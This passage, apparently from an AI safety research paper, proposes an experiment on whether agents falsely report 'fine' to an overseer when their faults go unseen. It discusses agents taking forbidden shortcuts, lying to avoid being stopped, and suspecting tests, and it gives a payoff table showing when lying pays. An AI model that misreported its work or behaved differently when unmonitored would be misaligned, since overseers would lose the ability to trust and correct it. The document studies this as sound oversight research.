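A signalling incentive is defined by comparing two games that differ in a single information link to the overseer, and none of these studies makes that comparison. The closest is the watched version in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' benchmark, where agents took the forbidden shortcut in 6 of 210 runs, compared with 4 in the baseline. The shortcut was so rare in the baseline that there was little room for watching to reduce it, and reliably detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 runs of each version. Being watched may also make a model suspect a test or remind it of the rules.

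Zaman and colleagues had an agent argue for a false claim in debates before jurors who leaned towards the claim, against it or neither way. They measured how far the jurors' beliefs moved, but we can't tell from that whether the agent argued less honestly before a sceptical jury.

A direct test could adapt the reporting example. An agent runs a series of jobs, and the experimenters secretly plant faults in some of them. After each job the agent reports "fine" or "fault" to an overseer. In half of the runs the overseer sees only the report, and in the other half they also see a log that records every fault. The agent always knows whether the overseer can see the log. The overseer follows a fixed rule and stops the agent whenever the report or the log shows a fault.

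The experimenters would also vary whether the overseer's decision affects the agent's score. When it does, the agent gets 10 for being allowed to continue. When it does not, the agent gets 10 regardless. An accurate report always earns 1 more, judged against the planted faults. When there is a fault, the agent earns:

| Does the decision affect the score? | Overseer sees | False report | Honest report |
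|---|---|---:|---:|
| Yes | Report only | 10 | 1 |
| Yes | Report and log | 0 | 1 |
| No | Report only | 10 | 11 |
| No | Report and log | 10 | 11 |

A model that responds to these incentives should lie only in the first row. If the log reduces lying just as much when the decision has no effect on the score, the model is reacting to the log itself rather than to the lost chance of influencing the overseer. Another version could send the log to an archive that other people can read but the overseer never does, which would keep the agent's conduct just as visible without giving the overseer any more information.

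A model that only reads about the score may not act to increase it. The experimenters should therefore run the test on an unmodified model and on copies trained with these payoffs as their reward. If only the trained copies follow the table, the diagram correctly describes the training objective but not the unmodified model's objective. The experimenters could also use Højmark and colleagues' method to train in beliefs about what the overseer can see, which would make the change harder to recognise as a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that a model suspected a test in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

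Because the overseer's rule is fixed, this experiment tests the single-agent theory. To test the theory of games, the experimenters would let the overseer see the results of past jobs and change the rule. In the earlier example of an agent that always reports "fine", a vigilant overseer could let every machine run when three in ten were faulty but had to stop them all when six in ten were. With the same payoffs and no log, lying would continue to benefit the agent when three in ten machines were faulty. When six in ten were faulty, lying would gain the agent nothing once the overseer learned that the reports were worthless. By changing only the proportion of faulty machines, the experimenters could see whether the overseer stops trusting the reports and whether the agent then starts to tell the truth.
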